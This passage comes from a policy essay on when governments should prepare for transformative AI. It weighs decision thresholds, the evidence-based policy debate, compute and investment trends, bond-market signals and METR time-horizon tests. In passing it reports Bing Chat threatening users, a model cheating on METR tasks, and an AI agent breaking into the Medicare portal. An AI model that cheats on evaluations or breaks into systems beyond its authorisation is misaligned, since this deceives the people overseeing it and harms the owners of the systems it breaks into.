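The comparison with AI is imperfect, mostly in ways that weaken the case for waiting. Norfolk's official can wait because records from decades of storms show how much a forecast improves in 12 hours, and because the next forecast will arrive on time. Nobody has such a record for transformative AI. Next year's evidence may be much clearer or just as confusing, and some of it will come only when a company chooses to publish it. An official who can't tell whether the situation is more like Norfolk's or Miami's shouldn't count on the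 larger value of waiting.

### Why cheap and reversible steps need less evidence

Regnier and Harr model an official who has a single, all-or-nothing action, and they list preparation in stages as a possible extension. Stages matter a great deal for AI because governments can take some steps long before they are sure they will need the rest.

The threshold for acting depends on cost, so a cheaper step with the same benefit can rest on a weaker signal. Being able to undo a step has a similar effect. Suppose that preparing still costs 10 units and averts 80, but that 8 of the 10 can be recovered if the event does not come. The government then gains 70 if the event occurs and loses 2 if it doesn't, so preparing is worthwhile if

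$$70p > 2(1-p)$$

which holds for any probability above 2.8%. With nothing recoverable, the threshold was 12.5%. The 5% probability that the early signal gives when the base rate is only 2% would therefore justify the recoverable version of the same preparation but not the permanent one.

Some steps are worth taking without any signal because they make a later response faster. Suppose a government could spend 1 unit now on preparation, such as drafting a law that officials can activate later or training people to test AI systems, and a late start would then avert 60% of the harm instead of 20%. The cost of acting on whichever signal comes first would fall from 12.1 to 10.9, including the unit spent. The preparation would be worth taking on if it cost up to about 2.3 units. The early signal would still be useful, since an early start would avert more harm than a late one.

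A step may be harder to reverse than it looks. A temporary rule can create an agency, a budget and a group of firms that have already paid to comply, which all make repeal less likely. An expiry date helps because the rule lapses unless somebody makes a case for keeping it. A company can lift a pause in training at any time, but it can't recover the months in which its competitors carried on, and an expiry date does little about that lost time.

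### The dispute over AI policy

AI policymakers have to make this choice without agreed numbers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report describes this dilemma but makes no policy recommendations.

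In the model, the main danger of acting too early is that it might avert much less than 80% of the harm, because nobody yet understands the problem. If it averted only 30%, the loss from acting on the early signal would be 19.6, slightly more than from waiting for the late one. The two policies break even at about 40%, so early action can fall well short of 80% and still beat a late response that averts 20%. Entrenchment adds to the danger, because a bad early rule may get in the way of a better one later.

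A common argument for acting early is that being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, dangerous systems could go into use without safeguards. If it arrived in 2050, the government would have paid early for testing equipment, skilled staff and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway. People who make this argument are claiming that the harm is large and that preparing costs little.

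Critics argue that preparing has hidden costs. Money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems. Rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies over small ones, and barriers to openly released models could leave power with a few developers. Rules may also hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never attempted. If these effects raised the cost of preparing from 10 to 30, never preparing would become the cheapest policy in the model by a small margin. The hidden costs are hard to check, but so is the benefit of preparing, since nobody can observe a disaster that was prevented.

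Sarma and colleagues also object that the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. The model has the same weakness. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold for an early start would fall from 12.5% to 0.125%, and hardly anyone could rule out a risk that small. But the threshold also depends on the share of the harm that a precaution averts. One that averts 0.05% of 10,000 units saves 5 units even if the event is certain, so it isn't worth spending 10. A very large possible harm therefore supports only precautions that probably work, not every precaution aimed at the danger.

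Sarma and colleagues favour investments that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. This approach lowers the net cost of preparing, because the money is not wasted if transformative AI never arrives. It also postpones the hardest choices. Sarma and colleagues accept that strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI is advancing quickly, and that under the shortest forecasts even the useful investments may not be ready in time.

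The argument over whether policy should wait for evidence covers several different disagreements. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote a range of people on the waiting side, all of them as targets for criticism:

- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the base rate. They argue that estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate it.
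- Martin Casado, a technology investor, disputes the size of the harm. He wants new rules only for risks that AI adds to those of existing computer systems.
- Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who opposed a 2024 California bill on AI safety, pointed to a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. They were asking for a late signal.
- Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors focus on the cost of commitment. In a 2024 article, they write that "highly committal policy" should rest on risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

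Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate the base rate, but a government still has to act as though it knew one. In the model, never preparing has the lowest expected loss of the five policies only if the base rate is below about 2%, and waiting for the late signal has the lowest only if the rate is between about 2% and 6.5%. A government that refuses to name a probability and waits is therefore making the same choice as one that thinks the event is unlikely.

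Casado's point could change the decision, because never preparing would lead to the smallest total loss if AI caused less than about a third of the 100 units of harm. But showing that AI caused so little of the harm also takes evidence, and the point applies better to familiar crimes such as fraud than to a change in the whole of society.

Requiring observed catastrophes before acting is the weakest of the four positions as a rule for timing. Preparation that starts after the harm has occurred prevents none of it, and in the model, waiting for such evidence results in a loss of 22.1, more than never preparing. Waiting could still make sense if the first disaster were small and a sign of larger ones to come.

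The position of Bommasani and colleagues fits the model well, because burdensome, irreversible measures need stronger evidence than light ones. Casper and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They argue that a limited understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such policies, including registering the most advanced systems, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

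So they mainly dispute the assumption that the late signal will appear by itself. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat sent some users threatening messages, and according to Casper and colleagues the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some effects of AI are also much harder to measure than others, so researchers study them less. And a good safety record can be misleading when the failure would be sudden. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, but nine successes in nine launches are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%.

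Missing evidence can change which policy is best. If a late start averts 70% of the harm, waiting for the late signal has the lowest expected loss, at 8.8. But if half of the events that should trigger that signal stay hidden, the expected loss from waiting rises to 14.5, while the expected loss from acting on the early signal stays at 12.6. Reporting rules can therefore help even people who prefer to wait, because waiting is a good policy only if the evidence becomes available.

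Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation, and they criticise the 2024 article for leaving out several authors' ties to companies. These are good reasons to check a claim that the evidence is insufficient, but they don't show that the claim is wrong, since an industry can have a selfish motive for making a correct argument.

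Casper and colleagues argue most persuasively for the cheapest measures. They call the downside of registering large AI systems practically negligible, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Independent risk assessments cost much more, and not every company has the staff for them. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers had already promised to carry out the most burdensome practices on the paper's list, but this is weaker evidence that smaller developers could do the same. Some also worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules later, and the paper answers that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is reasonable, but reports contain false alarms as well as real warnings, and either might persuade policymakers.

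The two sides are closer on these measures than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the other group gave regulators no particular role. The two sides still disagree about whether to make such measures compulsory now, and about how much a government could achieve if it waited for strong evidence before imposing stricter rules. The second question depends on how long each response takes, which is easier to investigate than the probability of transformative AI.

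## Early signals of transformative AI in computing power, investment and forecasts

A government that is willing to act on an early signal still has to decide which signals deserve it. The earliest candidates for transformative AI are the inputs that AI development needs, such as computing power and money, and the beliefs of people who follow it, which appear in surveys, forecasts and bond prices. Sarma and colleagues rate six signals in their RAND review:

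| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Assumes that current methods continue |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
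| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement across disciplines |

The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They are judgements and are not based on hit rates or false-alarm rates. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked it.

It is doubtful that computing power and investment are independent signals, because investment pays for computing power. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 1.65, like the hypothetical physical constraint in the first section. An observer who starts at a probability of 20% and counts both as independent evidence reaches 40%. If the second signal only repeats the first, the observer should reach 29%.

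### Computing power

Training compute is the total computing power used to develop a model. It should rise before transformative AI because larger training runs have produced more capable systems, and the chips and buildings must exist before a run can start. Training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and in early 2026 the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

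How much warning this gives depends on how much compute transformative AI needs. Write $N$ for that amount, $C$ for the largest run today and $g$ for the yearly growth factor. The time left is

$$t = \frac{\ln(N/C)}{\ln g}$$

At fivefold annual growth, each further factor of ten takes 1.4 years. Nobody knows $N$, so forecasters often use the computing capacity of the human brain as a stand-in, but estimates of that capacity differ by several factors of ten. A range of six factors of ten makes the date uncertain by almost 9 years if fivefold growth continues. If growth slows to 50% a year because no company can keep multiplying its spending, the same range covers 34 years. Modest changes in assumptions can therefore move a compute-based forecast by decades.

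Growth in compute would be a false alarm if larger training runs stopped producing abilities that matter outside tests. Compute can also fail to signal transformative AI if better training methods reduce $N$.

### Investment

Companies commit money before they have the computers, so investment should give slightly more warning than computing power. *AI-buumi imee pääomaa velkamarkkinoilta* (2026), from the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja, puts expected capital spending by the large technology companies at about $750 billion this year. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade.

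Spending on this scale is hard to fake, but a company can spend this much without believing that transformative AI is likely. Suppose a company gives it only a 10% chance, but expects to lose $1 trillion if a rival builds it first. Spending up to $100 billion to prevent that loss would be rational. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending and their forecasts aren't independent evidence.

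More of the money is also now borrowed. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Investors now demand a higher premium on such bonds and order less relative to the amount on offer. Debt makes both rises and falls in spending harder to interpret. Lenders could end the boom for reasons that have little to do with AI, and the resulting fall in spending would be weak evidence that the technology had stalled.

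### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into training a model and the errors it makes. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known ones for language models in January 2020. For compute, the relationship has the form

$$L = aC^{-k}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, and $a$ and $k$ are constants. If $k$ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, and the next factor of ten cuts it by 11% again.

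A scaling law lets a developer estimate the prediction error of a model it can't yet afford to train, so the warning lasts as long as it takes to pay for and build the larger computer. But the estimated error doesn't show which tasks the model will newly be able to do. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a system must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step it completes 12% of its attempts, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden ability to do the whole task.

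Scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, but continued scaling needs data as well as compute. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear whether machine-made text can fully replace it. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. If error kept falling at that scale but performance on unfamiliar problems stopped improving, the scaling law would have been a false alarm even though it held.

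### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Forecasts could in principle give decades of warning, because people can anticipate an event before anyone has built anything. In practice, they have moved a lot:

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
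| Metaculus: general AI | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | November 2027 (November 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: an automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |

When researchers answered the first survey question in 2016, the median forecast was 2061. It hardly changed over the next six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The 2022 results appeared nearly four months before ChatGPT was released, and the next survey came after it. The researchers may well have been reacting to ChatGPT. If so, the survey gave the public little extra warning, because anyone could already try ChatGPT themselves.

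The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than timing does. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for outperforming humans at every task. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) note in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the answers were already 75 years apart in the 2016 survey, although the two questions were worded to be logically equivalent.

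The last two rows of the table seem to conflict, since the Metaculus forecast moved nine months later while that of Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved about a year and a half earlier. The Metaculus dates come from copies of its question pages, and his from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead. Much of the difference is probably because the two forecasts are about different things. Kokotajlo's is for an automated coder, an AI that can do all the programming work of a company developing advanced AI. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a conversation with human judges and an old video game that it must learn from limited play. Faster progress in programming would bring an automated coder closer without helping much with these tests, which somebody also has to run. Metaculus's more demanding question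 on general AI stood at October 2032 in July 2026, slightly earlier than at the start of the year, so the platform's users were not simply becoming more pessimistic about progress. The rest of the difference could come from comparing one person's forecast with that of about 1,800 people, over different months.

The Metaculus shift is also less damaging than it looks. The forecast put the event 24 months away in the first copy and 25 months away in the second, eight months later. Forecasters would produce this shift if they gave the event the same 3% chance every month and learned nothing except that it hadn't happened yet. At that rate, the chance of the event not happening within eight months is 79%. But someone planning a two-year response would have seen a forecast that left just enough time on both occasions.

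Sarma and colleagues treat the long shift in forecasts towards earlier dates as a real signal, and its direction is consistent across methods. But forecasters read one another's work, so several methods can share a mistake. Consistent forecasters also shouldn't revise their forecasts in a predictable direction, so years of movement towards earlier dates suggest that they reacted too slowly at first. They might now be overreacting. An older analysis of 95 predictions found that people tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, though the data were limited.

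### The argument from interest rates

Bond prices offer a way to read beliefs without asking anyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in an online essay that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract lenders. A common simplification is

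$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + h$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The last term, $h$, is the yearly chance of an outcome so extreme that savings stop mattering.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that extinction ("doom") and unlimited abundance ("bliss") have the same effect on bond prices. High interest rates could therefore signal that an extreme outcome was coming, but not whether it would be good or bad.

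When the essay appeared, real rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), defines the good case as world growth above 30% a year. It also adds evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, including data on inflation-linked bonds in four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. This evidence comes from ordinary variations in growth, and none of those countries has experienced growth anywhere near 30% a year.

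The argument is strongest against confident predictions. If an extreme outcome has a probability $P$ of arriving before a bond matures in $n$ years, and nothing else changes, it raises the bond's yearly yield by about $(1-P)^{-1/n} - 1$:

| Chance before the bond matures | Added yield, 10-year bond | Added yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
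| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

A low 30-year interest rate is hard to reconcile with investors expecting a 50% chance of transformative AI. It is much weaker evidence against them expecting a 20% chance, because ordinary economic news can easily move the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

Critics dispute the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought valuable new goods, such as treatments that extend life, people might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction also may not stop saving, since their savings would still be useful if the fear proved wrong. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, strengthens the original prediction. In his model, households that are richer when the technology arrives control more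 AI labour, and rates rise substantially beforehand.

### What bond markets have done

The most direct test contradicted the theory's prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

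In a simple model, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations compatible with rising expectations of growth. For instance, AI gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

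Over a longer period, yields have risen. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point would have cut them by three points if the falls had lasted, so the falls must have faded or other forces must have outweighed them. *US-Anleihen* (2026), from a German investment site, reports a real yield of 3.19% on 30-year US bonds on 23 November 2026. The 10-year real yield was 2.78%, about a point higher than a year earlier but well below its record of 4.41% in January 2000.

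Investors may have several reasons for demanding more:

- Reuters' sources point to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. In Europe, defence and energy matter more than AI.
- Dolan, in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, adds expectations of an AI productivity boom, which is closest to what Chow and colleagues had in mind.
- An earlier *US-Anleihen* article attributes a jump of a quarter of a point within four trading days in November to expectations of higher central bank rates.

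If the whole rise in the 10-year bond's yield over the year reflected a new chance of an extreme outcome, that chance would be about 9.5% within ten years. The other explanations probably account for most of the rise, so the true figure is likely to be much lower. Borrowing to build data centres is especially easy to mistake for a sign that lenders expect an extreme outcome, because it increases demand for loans and so raises rates even if they expect nothing unusual from AI. It could also be self-limiting, since higher rates make the next data centre more expensive.

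### The view from 2020

An observer in 2020 already had most of these signals. The new scaling laws suggested that larger models would keep improving, and they did. GPT-3 scored about 43% on a broad test of expert knowledge that year, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. But the laws could not be used to predict when any particular ability would appear or how quickly companies would pay for larger models.

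The compute trend was less reliable in its details. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the compute behind landmark AI systems was doubling every three and a half months, which would have meant growth by a factor of about 145,000 over five years. Growth of fourfold to sixfold a year gives a factor of only 1,000 to 8,000 over the same period. The error in timing is much smaller, because compute growing fivefold a year reaches a factor of 145,000 in a little over seven years instead of five.

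The most influential compute-based forecast came from Ajeya Cotra in 2020. She estimated how many computations the human brain performs, projected trends in hardware and spending, and asked when a developer could afford to train a comparable system. Her median for transformative AI was 2050, with a 10% chance before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2100. By 2022 she had moved the median to 2040, and later analyses using similar models and newer data give a date of about 2030.

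This shows that the 2050 median was an unreliable basis for planning, though not that it was wrong, since transformative AI has not arrived. Someone who had planned on having thirty years would have had to cut ten from the plan within two years. The 10% chance before 2030 was the more useful part of the forecast. Under the invented figures in the previous section, 10% is slightly too low to justify preparations that can't be undone, but more than enough to justify ones that mostly can be. An observer in 2020 therefore had a reason to start on inexpensive steps, such as training people to test AI systems, even without believing that transformative AI was close.

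Expert opinion from the period is harder to score. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people were paid for, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but it can't be judged right or wrong because there is no agreed count of the tasks AI could do by then.

### Reading the same signals and expecting little

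Some people accept that compute and investment are growing quickly and still expect no transformative AI soon. They doubt different steps between that growth and transformative AI.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, doubts that more compute will be enough to reach human-level AI. He argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. On his view, rising investment in current methods is a false alarm, although the same computers might be useful for a better method.

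Others rely on market prices, which seem to show that investors don't expect transformative AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors did expect it, interest rates would be high, shares in companies that own AI would be expensive and shares in companies it could replace would be cheap. This evidence has since weakened. Real yields have risen, and Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), an asset manager's newsletter, describes sharp falls in the shares of financial firms, property brokers and freight companies over fears that AI would disrupt them. The same newsletter reports a poll in which nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the level at which the economy is in balance. Those economists either don't expect growth to accelerate much or doubt that faster growth would raise rates.

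Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. Regulation, liability and the reorganisation of workplaces could delay the use of even very capable systems, as happened with electricity. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who reason this way expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later, though some expect human-level AI much sooner. More compute, more investment or earlier forecasts of capability would do little to change their minds, because they already accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that people will adopt it quickly.

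## Capability tests as signals of transformative AI

Capability tests measure what AI systems can do, whereas computing power and investment are inputs to AI development. A high score helps show whether larger training runs produce more capable systems, which spending alone can't show. But it comes later than the spending, and it doesn't show whether firms will use the system. It is easier to recognise than the research milestones that serve as canaries, because a test has written criteria for passing.

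### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
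2. An AI system attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

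METR (2026) estimates, in a March post on its modelling assumptions, that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6, which is close to the value the post implies for this model.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success is roughly even across tasks of that length, but varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

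The estimates are also rough. METR has only about 230 tasks, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a few of them simply suited the model. Because so few tasks can change the estimate by almost five hours, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more capable.

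### An extrapolation to month-long tasks

Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should think again once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from Opus 4.6 is

$$n = \log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

Multiplying $n$ by the doubling time gives the wait. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) finds a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours, for three starting points:

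| Doubling time | 12 hours (50% success) | 7.2 hours (50%, private tasks only) | 1.2 hours (80% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| 4 months | 15 | 18 | 28 |
| 196 days | 25 | 29 | 46 |

At a 50% success rate, the date falls between January 2027 and mid-2028. At 80%, it could be as late as the end of 2029.

The calculation assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated level at which the curve flattens.

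The calculation also depends on which past period is used, and the 89-day figure covers only about two years. The choice of tasks affects the result too. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

METR's time horizon measure also depends on knowing how long the tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five had measured times. METR thinks most of its longest tasks probably take people less time than it has assumed. Correcting for this would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, according to one very uncertain method.

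METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

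Suppose a working week is 40 hours and Astra's time horizon had reached that length when it was released in September. Starting from 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time would have predicted 40 hours, the 89-day doubling time just over 60 and the 196-day one about 25. Another 7 months at the new rate would bring the horizon to 167 hours in about April 2027. The close match with the four-month doubling time may be partly luck, since "about a working week" is a loose, second-hand figure and the tasks have changed.

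Extrapolations can also underestimate the pace of progress. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, measured the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. It forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up by the same team, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

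When the horizon doubles this quickly, a slow response has to start at a level that looks harmless. Suppose a government wants its response in place before AI can do month-long tasks, and needs 27 months, as in the earlier example of a two-year response after a three-month reporting delay. With four-month doublings, it has to start when the horizon is only about 1.6 hours. Leading models passed that level in the spring of 2025, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and OpenAI's o3 at about two hours. With the same reporting delay, a government that needs only one month to respond could wait until the horizon reached 84 hours.

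### How tests stop giving warning

A test gives warning only while there is room for scores to rise. METR's task set in spring 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours and, according to The Decoder, only five of 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the set could measure, and METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours on it as unreliable. The set is therefore reliable only up to a task length more than three doublings short of a working month.

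When a model scores near the top of a test, the scoring rules can affect the result more than the model's ability does. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizon estimates from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. That range covers 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

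Even a hard test can quickly become too easy to measure progress, as happened in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by experts, to last far longer than ordinary tests. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected the test and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But faulty problems can't explain most of a rise of over 90 points. An official who checked once a year could have seen the score go from near the bottom to near the top between two checks.

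Once models score near the maximum on a test, a flat score no longer shows that progress has stopped. In 2023, GPT-4 reached 86% on MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. An observer can't tell from those scores whether the models have become slightly better or far better.

Written summaries of AI's abilities go out of date just as fast. Sarma and colleagues offer a table of indicators to follow, with their status in early 2026:

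| Domain | Status in early 2026 | Question that progress would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Are current methods enough? |
| Automation of AI research | Large reported gains in productivity, but people still set the direction | Could AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic usefulness | Some workers more productive, no effect yet in national statistics | How long does economic change take after a capability appears? |
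| Investment in computing | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Do returns diminish at very large scale? |
| Capabilities that affect national security | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Are systems moving from knowledge to action? |

The statuses in the table have gone out of date faster than the questions in the right-hand column. The first row was partly out of date from the start. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles intended to resist memorisation, and another chapter of the same review reports February scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Opus 4.6. By September, the FrontierMath half of the row was out of date too. The status in the last row had also begun to look doubtful by the summer, when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, although one break-in doesn't establish a general ability.

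### The first impressive tasks to fall

A single striking achievement, which some people watch for instead of a test score, can be a misleading signal because the first impressive tasks AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, years earlier than many experts had expected. Both programs were real advances, but each could play only its own game, so anyone who had treated chess or Go as a test of general intelligence would have received a false alarm.

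A simple model shows why this keeps happening. Suppose observers judge ten tasks to be equally hard, at 100 on some scale. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20. AI improves steadily and masters each task when its ability reaches the task's true difficulty. On average, the easiest task has a true difficulty of about 69, so the first success comes well before AI's ability reaches 100. By the fifth success, its ability is about 98. One surprising success is therefore weak evidence of general ability, but several in unrelated fields are much stronger evidence.

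This reasoning fails if the observers' errors are not independent. If they had overestimated all ten tasks by 30 points, even the fifth success would come at about 68. The reasoning can also become an excuse, because no test result will warn someone who assumes that every task AI masters must have been easy. And unlike Deep Blue, a single present-day model does well on tests in many fields.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI test scores would rise. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of these scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and superforecasters still did so in the second year. They may have overestimated how hard the tests were, or underestimated how fast AI was improving in general. Only the second mistake would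 mean that transformative AI was closer than they thought. Checking whether high scores carry over to work outside the tests is one way to tell which mistake they made.

### From test scores to real work

METR gives several reasons why its test results may not carry over to most jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. When METR judged AI work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. Its human completion times also come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

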